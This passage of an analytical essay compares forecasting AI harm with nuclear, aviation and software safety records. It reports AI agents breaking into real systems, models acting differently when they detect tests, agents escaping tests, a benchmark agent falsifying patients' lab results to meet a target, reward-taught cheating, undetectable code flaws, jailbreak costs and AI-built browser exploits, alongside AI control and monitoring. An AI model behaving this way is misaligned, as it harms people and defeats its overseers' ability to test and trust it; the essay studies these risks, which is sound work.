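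The reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. There are several basic types, each with its own generations, and manufacturers adapt individual plants to local flood and earthquake risks. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those designs had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer replies that if accidents at other reactors are not evidence about a plant, neither are their years without accidents. Without aviation's design stability, engineers also learn fewer and more general lessons, such as not to put all the backup generators underground.

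But experience can refute an optimistic prediction long before it could confirm one. WISE International's figures imply a total of about 15,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in that time would be only about 4%. The world has had Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Fewer accidents, with a few enormous ones

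The most detailed statistical study of nuclear accidents is *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017). They collected 175 accidents at reactors and elsewhere in the nuclear industry and compared them by cost in 2013 dollars. They explain in an earlier version (2015) that the cost includes cleanup, evacuation, lost production and $6 million for each death.

Accidents costing over $20 million have become less frequent since the 1970s, which fits the engineered-systems forecast. The rate dropped after Chernobyl in 1986 and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide. In the 2015 version, the median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

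The largest accidents did not shrink. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. In the list that the campaign group Beyond Nuclear reproduces, Fukushima cost $166 billion, the next most expensive accident $15.5 billion and the fifteenth $1 billion.

Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is:

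*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*u*)^(−*α*)

Here *u* is the smallest cost they count, and *α* measures how quickly larger accidents become rarer. They estimate that *α* is between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.55, an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

When *α* is below 1, the distribution has an infinite average. Real losses have some limit, but the average then depends on that limit, which can't be determined from any accident record. In the 2015 version, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one can cost ten times as much.

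Some of the worst accidents may be larger than a heavy tail would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call these "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond some point an accident sets off further failures and becomes uncontrollable. In the 2015 data, the four largest radiation releases form a separate cluster well above the trend for smaller ones. The result was statistically significant but rests on only 15 releases, and the evidence from costs was weaker. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports further tests and also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings.

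### Objections to the study

Some specialists reject this kind of analysis. The 2015 version of the study describes three of their objections:

- Most safety calculations cover only part of the danger, such as faults that begin inside the plant, so their results should not match the full accident record.
- Every reactor is unique, which makes it impossible to assign a risk to a particular plant from the record of others.
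- The industry learns from each accident, so the old record describes reactors that no longer exist. After the 1957 Windscale accident in Britain, for example, engineers adopted the principle of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Three Mile Island led to realistic control-room simulators.

The first objection explains why the predictions were too low, but it doesn't make them more useful to the public. A tsunami set off the Fukushima disaster. Downer reports that the plant's safety assessments were wrong about the danger from tsunamis and relied on the false assumption that the backup generators would fail independently of one another.

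Wheatley and colleagues answer the other two by pointing out that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that are all different and all learning. That is a fair reply for frequent losses, but it is less convincing for disasters as large as Fukushima, because there have been only two.

The cost estimates are also uncertain. The 2015 version put Chernobyl at about $30 billion, whereas the published version ranks it alongside or above Fukushima. The forecast also changed, from a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years to a 50% chance within 60 to 150 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary of the research based on 216 events, gives the same range. Better reporting of small accidents after 1979 may explain some of the fall in the typical cost. Most reactors in the data are second-generation designs, and newer ones might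 do better.

The general pattern is more reliable than these exact forecasts. Wheatley told the University of Sussex that reforms after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had helped, but "did not sufficiently remove the possibility of extreme disasters". Nuclear engineers therefore made accidents less frequent, but the lower frequency was little evidence of how bad the worst accident could be.

### Why a learning curve may not cover a catastrophe

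An industry can learn from an accident only if people survive it and can still make changes. Aviation lost two Comets and went on to build better jets, but a catastrophe that killed most people, or left nobody able to correct the AI systems that caused it, would allow no second attempt. People also could not be alive to consult a record that included such a catastrophe, so its absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a survivable disaster can slow learning. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which is generally thought to have severely limited its potential. With fewer reactors, the industry had less experience to learn from.

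Heavy-tailed losses can make a technology look much safer than it is. Suppose a technology has one accident a year, with costs in these proportions:

| Cost of the accident | Share of accidents | Contribution to the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 9% | $9 million |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | $90 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion |

The true average is about $1.1 billion. After 50 years, there is a 60% chance that neither of the two largest kinds of accident has happened, in which case the recorded average would be about $10 million. If engineers prevent 90% of the two smaller kinds, the number of accidents falls by about 90%, but the expected loss falls by less than 1%. The worst single losses grow in Trout and colleagues' data, which suggests that AI may follow a similar pattern.

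A clean record also gives only a weak upper limit on the risk. General-purpose AI has been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper limit is about 0.75 catastrophes a year. Counting billions of conversations instead of years gives a far lower limit, but only if each conversation carries the same small risk. If the danger instead arrives with each new model, the number of models is the right count. After 100 major models without a catastrophe, the risk from the next one could still be as high as 3%.

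Finally, experience with a weaker system may not apply to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. It also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review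 was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

If METR is right, the models' good record resembles that of the Therac-20 radiation machine, whose hardware locks hid software faults by keeping them from causing harm. Limited capability likewise keeps a model's bad tendencies from doing much damage, and developers remove some of that protection each time they make a more capable model.

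Anthropic's risk assessments have already become less reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A year later, Anthropic rated the risk from more capable models as low rather than very low.

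### Do large failures give warning?

The first catastrophe of its kind might still have smaller precursors. The sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had always preceded them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains that later researchers mostly followed Turner in treating disasters as failures of foresight, which organizations could in principle prevent. Both the 737 MAX crashes and the Hugging Face break-in fit this description.

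The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed, arguing that trivial faults in a complex system sometimes combine in ways that nobody could have foreseen. His main example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that showed they were closed. Then a relief valve stuck, while a faulty indicator suggested that it was working. Each fault was ordinary, and because plants have many such faults that lead to nothing, investigators could recognize these ones as warnings only after the accident.

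Downer adds a third kind of disaster, the epistemic accident, in which engineers act on a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. In 1988 an 18-foot section of an Aloha Airlines 737's fuselage tore away in flight, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had believed that inspectors would find fatigue cracks long before the metal failed, and that any tear would stop at the edge of a small panel. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative technologies, which would include AI. Engineers also learn a great deal from these accidents, provided the first one is survivable.

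Precursors are therefore worth looking for, but finding none is only modestly reassuring. AI developers have an advantage over nuclear engineers here, because they can search records of nearly everything their models did. After finding that its Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident because Anthropic had left out some tests with internet access.

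Forecasting disasters from near misses also requires estimating how often near misses escalate. If agents break out of a test ten times a year and one escape in 1,000 leads to a disaster, a disaster happens about once a century on average, but if one in 50 does, it happens about every five years. Researchers can count the escapes, but they can't learn the chance of escalation from a record without disasters. If disasters behave like dragon kings, extreme events that don't fit the pattern of smaller ones, extrapolating from small failures will also underestimate the chance of the largest disasters.

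### Can developers test each step?

If capability grows gradually, developers can test each model before building a stronger one. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The results suggested an advance roughly in line with the existing trend. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

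This supports the view that capability grows in manageable steps. However, METR said its tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little warning if evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed it. A small increase in general capability could also make a new kind of failure possible, such as an agent copying itself somewhere its developer can't reach.

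In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary business caution would provide a further test, because an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical roles before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they expect its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important.

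The argument works well for carelessness and overly literal obedience, which should show up in minor jobs. It works less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations but always behaves well when it recognizes a test, which it does nine times out of ten. Testers will see it misbehave only 1% of the time. More tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely without revealing the 10%. One limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

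A minor job in the real world is a better test than a simulation, since the model has no simulation to recognize. But a deceptive model that was waiting for more power would also do a minor job well, so good performance would not show that a model was trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception and put defences outside the model. These measures may succeed, but the evidence of safety would have to come from them rather than from the model's record in minor jobs.

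Companies may also give models more responsibility sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this and several of the other complaints ordinary business. Claude presumably earned that work by doing smaller tasks well, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But helping to build the next generation of AI is a major role, and Claude took it on while METR still doubted that Anthropic's methods could rule out misalignment.

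### Which harms a base rate can forecast

A base rate is useful for AI harms that are frequent, survivable and limited in size, if the systems causing them change slowly enough. Driverless-taxi crashes meet these conditions best. Harmful chatbot replies and medical software errors also happen often enough to measure a trend, but researchers need better counts of how often people use these systems. Past losses can help forecast ordinary fraud and data theft for a year or two, until attackers find a new method.

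Break-ins by AI agents are an intermediate case. With better reporting, researchers could soon estimate how often they happen, but not how bad the worst ones will be.

A forecaster needs a causal model for an AI-assisted pandemic, a lasting loss of human control, or the simultaneous failure of many services that depend on one AI model. A causal model sets out the steps that would lead to the disaster and the evidence about each. To cause a pandemic with AI's help, for instance, someone would have to get past an AI model's safeguards, obtain the materials, produce a pathogen and spread it. For some steps, the forecaster can use base rates, such as how often jailbreaks succeed or suppliers miss a suspicious order.

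The nuclear predictions also show how causal models can go wrong. Engineers left out important sequences of events and treated linked failures as independent, which made disaster look less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI risk has no useful reference class and that nobody has a model of it precise enough to support a probability. They are probably right that any single figure would be misleading, but a causal model can still show where a disaster could be stopped, such as at the purchase of laboratory materials, even if nobody agrees on how likely it is.

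## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Even for harms that people can forecast from a base rate, they have to choose which past cases to learn from. The ten cases differ in several ways that might explain why harm fell in some and persisted in others. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Case | Harm rate | Adaptive adversaries | Design stability | Who pays for harm | Approval before use | Attributing harm | Investigation |
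|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliners | Fell for 50 years | Few | High | Airlines, manufacturers, insurers | Yes | Easy | Thorough, often late |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two early crashes | None | High, except for new software | Boeing, airlines, insurers | Yes, partly delegated | Easy | Quick, but the fix came too late |
| General-purpose software | Unclear per use | Many | Low | Mostly customers | No | Easy for outages, harder for theft | Uneven |
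| Hijacking | Fell sharply, with relapses | Yes | High | Airlines and victims | Yes, plus passenger screening | Easy | Police and official inquiries |
| Cars and medical devices | Fell for cars until 2014, unknown for devices | Few | Low for software | Manufacturers and drivers | Devices only | Easier for cars | By regulators, often slow |
| Driverless taxis | Low, perhaps falling | Few | Low | Mostly the operator | Permit in some states | Easy | Good crash reports |
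| Attacks on AI models | Falling on some tests | Yes | Low | Mostly users and victims | No | Hard | Mostly research, few real attacks |
| Chatbots and generated media | Flat or falling per use | Many, for misuse | Low | Mostly victims so far | No | Hard | Mostly news reports |
| AI agent break-ins | Unknown | Disputed | Low | Unsettled | No | Hard | Quick, limited and voluntary |
| Nuclear reactors | Fell, then levelled off | Few | Low | Mostly the operator | Yes | Easy for large accidents | Detailed, but lessons are general |

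### Adversaries

Harm can occur without adversaries and can fall while they remain active, which weakens the popular explanation that adversaries are behind software's poor record. No attacker caused the 737 MAX crashes or the CrowdStrike outage, and US hijackings fell sharply while people were still trying to seize aircraft. Worldwide, hijackings fell less steeply, from about 60 a year in the five years before 1973 to roughly 20 to 40 a year from 1973 to 2001, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. Air traffic grew throughout that period, so the rate per flight fell further than the count.

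The same airlines and regulators have had less success against jamming of satellite navigation, because a navy that jams signals doesn't pass through a checkpoint or risk prison. Defenders seem to do best when they control access and a failed attack leaves the attacker worse off.

Adversaries also make past data less useful. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that accident risks are fairly stable once people have identified them, so a large enough record gives reasonable estimates. Attackers keep changing their methods, which makes estimates from old attacks much less reliable. Safety rules can also overlook attackers. The FDA already required medical device makers to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

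### Design stability and lasting corrections

Design stability fits the record somewhat better. Airliners changed slowly and became much safer. Downer says that military aircraft, whose designers accept more innovation in return for small advantages in combat, are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. Military aircraft also do more dangerous work, so innovation probably explains only part of the gap. In software, OpenBSD's old code became safer while its developers left it in place.

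But some technologies improved without a stable design. The death rate per mile fell for nearly half a century while carmakers constantly redesigned their cars. Waymo's crash rate has stayed far below that of human drivers through repeated software updates. A dangerous change can also go unnoticed in a mostly stable design, as it did when Boeing presented the MAX's new software as a modification of an existing system.

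Whether corrections last is probably what best separates the cases where harm fell from those where it persisted. A correction can last because the design is stable, so the next aircraft has the same weak point as the previous one and the same fix works. It can also last if it doesn't depend on the part that changes. Seat belts work in new car models, and airport checkpoints work on new passengers. But repairing a line of code does nothing for the code that replaces it, and blocking one jailbreak may do little against the next.

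This explanation could be circular, since it's easy to see that harm fell and conclude afterwards that the correction lasted. A forecaster can avoid this by asking beforehand whether a correction will still apply after the next redesign or after attackers change their methods. The answer will sometimes be wrong, as it would have been for metal detectors, which looked like a lasting correction until hijackers brought plastic guns and flammable liquids.

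### Liability, approval and investigation

Liability matches the differences in safety less closely. Software companies pay for little of the harm they cause, and the harm has persisted. But Boeing risked enormous losses and still released a dangerous aircraft. Carmakers were liable for defects both while death rates were falling and after the decline stopped. Accidents in older private aircraft fell after Congress ended manufacturers' liability for them.

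Liability may also be weakest where AI has the most adversaries. Qi and colleagues explain that a US court could hold a company liable for harm from a model with no safeguards. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed its safeguards, the court might decide the company didn't cause the harm. Developers can also argue that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks.

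Regulatory approval before use also has a mixed record. Cars became safer even though US manufacturers certify their own models, and regulators had approved the reactors that melted down.

Falling harm correlates more closely with easy attribution and good investigation. This is partly because nobody can calculate a reliable harm rate without knowing what caused the harm. Software and chatbots may have improved either more or less than their records suggest. Investigation still matters, since a company can't make a lasting correction without finding the cause. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one, and that regulators of deployed AI systems have not yet committed to doing the same. For example, European rules do not require an independent investigation of an AI incident, according to GovAI.

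### Why ten cases can't settle the question

The favourable features tend to occur together. Jet airliners have almost all of them and general-purpose software has almost none, so we can't tell which feature matters most by comparing the two. Even if the table's six explanatory features were all yes-or-no, they would allow 64 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The cases also aren't a random sample. Three come from aviation, and most are well known because something about them was extreme.

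There may also be no single most important feature. Downer argues that service experience, design stability and recursive practice achieve a great deal only in combination. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on disasters in aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, likewise concludes that AI safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and incentives around a model. If so, borrowing only one part of aviation's system could help less than hoped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study nuclear and aviation regulation as models for domestic AI rules are generally optimistic about adapting them. Their optimism is more reasonable if governments adopt reporting, investigation and enforcement together.

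Comparisons within an industry, such as between hijackers and jammers or between civil and military aircraft, are stronger evidence than comparisons between industries because fewer other conditions differ. They still involve only a few examples, so the case that corrections last remains tentative.

### Does AI supply its own adversary?

Human attackers already try to misuse AI. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI would create the same difficulty even without an attacker, which would make security a better guide to AI than aviation.

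Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Someone feeding it a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might construct one. Yudkowsky says that what matters is the optimisation rather than the enemy, because any process that searches hard for a particular result can reach rare states that its designers never considered.

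Qi and colleagues express the difference between accidents and attacks mathematically. Let *L*(*d*, *x*) be the harm that a design *d* causes in situation *x*. An engineer trying to prevent accidents looks for the design with the lowest average harm over the situations that normally arise:

min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *x*)]

An engineer defending against attackers has to assume that they will choose the worst situation they can find:

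min over *d* of max over *x* of *L*(*d*, *x*)

Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI moves its developers from the first problem towards the second, because the AI selects *x* instead of encountering it by chance. Suppose one plan in a million satisfies the developer's rules in a harmful way and earns an unusually high score. A system that tries 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. A system that compares a billion plans will find about 1,000 of them and choose one because it scores best.

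Arbital's *AI safety mindset* discusses the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI rewarded for compressing what it observes would do science and create art. The article objects that the AI could score far higher by producing encrypted streams of zeros, which look random, and then revealing the key, which makes them trivial to compress. The AI in this example finds the highest-scoring strategy, which its designer had not imagined, without intending any harm.

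People with the security mindset therefore try to rely on fewer assumptions. A programmer might protect passwords by encrypting them and hiding the key elsewhere, but an attacker who can read the password file can probably read the key too. A safer program stores each password only in a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse. For AI, Yudkowsky recommends a system that stops and waits for approval after improving by a set amount, so that its safety does not depend on an operator noticing in time.

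### Pope's reply

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that the training process is not an opponent. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score. If a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat that method.

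Pope accepts that some users are adversaries, and that a badly misaligned AI would be one too. But he argues that a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with today's efforts to avoid building it. He also thinks security gives poor intuitions about machine learning. For example, swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model usually does little damage, while swapping two steps of an encryption method usually ruins it.

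The second argument is weaker than the first. A system that tolerates arbitrary changes may not tolerate one chosen to cause trouble, and image classifiers fail badly when an attacker chooses the change. Pope's point about gradient descent is much harder to dismiss, but it applies to a method's success at producing good systems. If a method instead produced one system that behaved well in 99% of situations, a capable system that searched for high scores might seek out the other 1%.

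### The rejoinder

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that adversarial effects can arise without an adversary. Developers may assume, for example, that the AI they are training can't learn a certain harmful behaviour from its data. If that assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to discover the behaviour, so the developers would be better off with a weaker one. Their interests then conflict with the AI's ability to learn, even if the AI has no hostile aim.

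In one of the essay's examples, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for small adult populations. Some groups became less fertile, as one might have expected, but in others the adults ate more eggs and larvae. Evolution produced several ways to meet Wade's criterion without any intent to spoil the experiment.

A closer example is an AI that writes code, earning rewards for good performance and losing them when its trainers find a security flaw. It gets the full reward when they can't detect a flaw, so enough repetition teaches it to write flaws they can't detect. The trainers have caused this problem themselves, but handling it resembles dealing with a dishonest employee.

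A reader of the essay objected that false assumptions can cause disasters in a nuclear reactor or an aircraft control system, though neither understands anything. An intelligent system might also notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author answered that the crucial assumptions are about what the AI will learn. This narrows the claim to cases where learning more makes the AI more dangerous.

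The examples show that optimisation can produce adversarial effects, but not how often ordinary training will do so, which is the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky expects most ways of training a very capable AI to give it goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Pope expects training on human data, with reasonable rewards, to produce something much closer to human values.

### What each side predicts

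If Yudkowsky is right, a safeguard that works on today's models will hold only until a model is capable enough to get around it, and a weaker model's good record will be little evidence that its successor is safe. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the prediction in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Adler's review of the book compares the problem to landing on Mars, because tests done before the spacecraft arrives can only approximate the conditions there.

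If Pope is right, good training methods will mostly keep working as models improve, because nothing is adapting to defeat them. Serious failures would then come mainly from human attackers, or from developers who reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. In 2023 he put the chance of doom at about 5%, so he didn't regard the danger as negligible.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The criticism is fair, given how confident their prediction is. But nobody has trained a superintelligence, so Pope's view also depends on extrapolating from weaker systems.

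Both sides can find support in the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's agents behaved much like adversaries, although no user had told them to attack anyone. But earlier training had rewarded cheating, which is the kind of mistake Pope warns about.

Developers can prepare for either possibility through AI control, which means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring it in case it tries to get around its instructions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that investing more in control will probably achieve more than investing more in alignment. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that more capable agents will require better ones. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

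They are cautiously optimistic, partly because the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was doing little harm and the agents were still bad at hiding it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the known cases leave out any that agents hid successfully.

### Different kinds of AI use

AI products and projects differ from one another as much as the ten cases do.

| Kind of AI use | Closest cases | Adversaries | Will corrections last? | Attributing harm | Approval before use |
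|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated devices and vehicles | Medical devices, driverless taxis | Few | Often, if the same tests suit each version | Fairly easy | Common |
| Chatbots | Software, with aviation-like learning from accidents | Many users seeking forbidden help | Those outside the model are more likely to | Hard | Rare |
| Autonomous agents | Software, the 2026 break-ins | Outsiders, and possibly the agent | Limits on access may, but retraining may not | Hard without good records | Rare |
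| Frontier models in development | The 2026 break-ins, nuclear reactors | Possibly the model | Uncertain for a more capable model | Easier inside the company | Rare |

The categories describe uses, so one model can belong to several of them. A hospital could use a model to help read scans under a regulator's supervision while the same model answers the public's questions as a chatbot and sends emails as an agent. Its record in the hospital would be weak evidence of its risk as an agent, because as an agent it has different powers and faces different attackers.

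Frontier models can also do harm before they become products, which makes them easy to overlook. Any count of harm per customer or per sale would miss the Hugging Face breach. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

A single base rate for AI can rise even when every kind of AI becomes safer. Suppose chatbots cause 20 harmful events per million tasks and agents cause 200, and agents do 1% of all tasks. The overall rate is 21.8 per million. The next year both rates fall by 20%, to 16 and 160, but agents now do 10% of the tasks. The overall rate rises by 39%, to 30.4 per million.

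## Observations that would tell the two forecasts apart

Ten past cases can't settle which forecast fits AI, but new observations could. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Supporters of the two base rates could do the same by agreeing in advance on what to measure and which results would count against each forecast.

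An observation helps to choose between two forecasts only if it is much more likely under one than the other. A rising count of incidents doesn't help while use is growing quickly, because the software forecast implies more incidents, and so does the engineered-systems forecast unless the harm rate falls very steeply. For example, *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that data breaches rose in the first half of the year, which people on both sides would have expected.

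### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Engineered-systems forecast | Software forecast | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm per unit of use | Falls year after year | Stays roughly level | Yes, if the measure of use is good |
| Recurrence of a corrected failure | Rare, even in a new form | Common in a slightly different form | Yes |
| Safety results across model versions | Mostly improve | Go up and down without a trend | Yes, over several versions |
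| Cost of attacking the cheapest capable model | Rises across generations | Stays low or drops back | Yes, for misuse |
| Time from incident to correction across the industry | Shortens | Stays long at some companies | Partly |
| Share of serious incidents independently investigated | Rises | Stays low | Weakly |
| Insurers' prices and exclusions | Explicit cover spreads and gets cheaper | Exclusions spread | Weakly |
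| Largest loss of the year | Rises at first, then levels off | Keeps rising | Hardly, while use is growing |

### Harm per unit of use

The harm rate is the most direct indicator. The best current figure for AI in general comes from Trout and colleagues, who found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data noisy.

A slow improvement would be hard to detect even with good data. If the harm rate fell by 7% in a year, as in aviation, researchers would need about 1,500 comparable incidents in each year for the difference to be statistically significant. To detect a fall by half, they would need only about two dozen in each year. A few years of data could therefore confirm that AI is becoming safer quickly, but not rule out that it is improving at aviation's pace.

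Surveys can measure some harms without relying on journalists or on companies' disclosures. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. They show no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This result doesn't contradict the rise in reported breaches, since the periods differ and a company can report a breach that its customers never notice. Three months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and a poll can miss a small increase.

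For harms to AI's own users, such as bad medical advice, a survey could measure exposure too. The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. If pollsters asked the same people how much they use AI and whether it has harmed them, they could calculate the rate of harm directly. This would not work for hacking, because the relevant exposure is how much the attackers use AI.

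### What carries over to the next model

Whether a correction lasts seems to best distinguish the cases where harm fell from those where it persisted, so tests of successive models are especially informative. The results so far are mixed.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules when pressed to meet a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that those patients would qualify. Across 12 recent models, the share of runs with serious misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

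The researchers also tested the predecessors of nine of these models. The newer version behaved better in five cases and worse in four, which is about what one would expect if new versions were as likely to get worse as better. The researchers warn that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often such misconduct happens in real use, but it is suitable for comparing versions of the same product.

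Other comparisons show safety both improving and worsening between versions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), resistance to matched attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain disappeared in the next minor update. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines the gap between AI models' ability to write working code and their ability to write secure code. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in the middle generation and narrowed later. Comparing only the oldest and newest models would have suggested steady progress.

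These results look more like software's record than aviation's, but they are weak evidence so far. The engineered-systems forecast doesn't require every version to be safer than the last, just as the airline record includes bad years. If the same tests still showed no trend after another five or six generations, that would be much stronger evidence for the software forecast.

To measure recurrence, testers should check whether the same kind of failure returns in a new form, since an old attack can stop working simply because the model has changed. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4–7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, but this doesn't establish that Google's corrections lasted. New attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma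 3, up from 19.0% against Gemma 2, before the rate fell to 12.3% against Gemma 4. Testers should also define a successful attack carefully, because counting every answer that wasn't a refusal in this study would have overstated the number of harmful answers at least twofold.

### The cost of an attack

In July 2026, a universal jailbreak for the leading model that was easiest to break cost an estimated $58. Attackers can also use capable models whose weights are freely available.

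Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with one of these models, GLM 5.3. Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The model used these fixes to develop attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the experiment in an isolated test environment. They could not do the same with Chrome.

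That $1,000 is a useful baseline, but a later fall would not prove that defences had weakened. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the same attack would cost about $77 after one year, even if Firefox were no easier to break. Testers should therefore report how much AI work an attack takes as well as its price.

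Defenders benefit from cheaper AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend tracking the balance between attack and defence in each field, not just attackers' abilities. For browsers, that could mean comparing the cost of building an attack with the cost of finding the flaw, fixing it and getting the fix to users.

### Investigation and correction

Nobody publishes the share of serious AI incidents that outsiders investigate, and the number of incidents is unknown. GovAI finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. METR and Redwood's six-day study of the Hugging Face breach is the closest recent example of an independent investigation.

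A rising share would show that one cause of aviation's improvement was present, but not that AI was getting safer. Airline accident rates fell even though countries finished barely half of their investigations. The share could also rise because companies stopped reporting incidents they did not want investigated.

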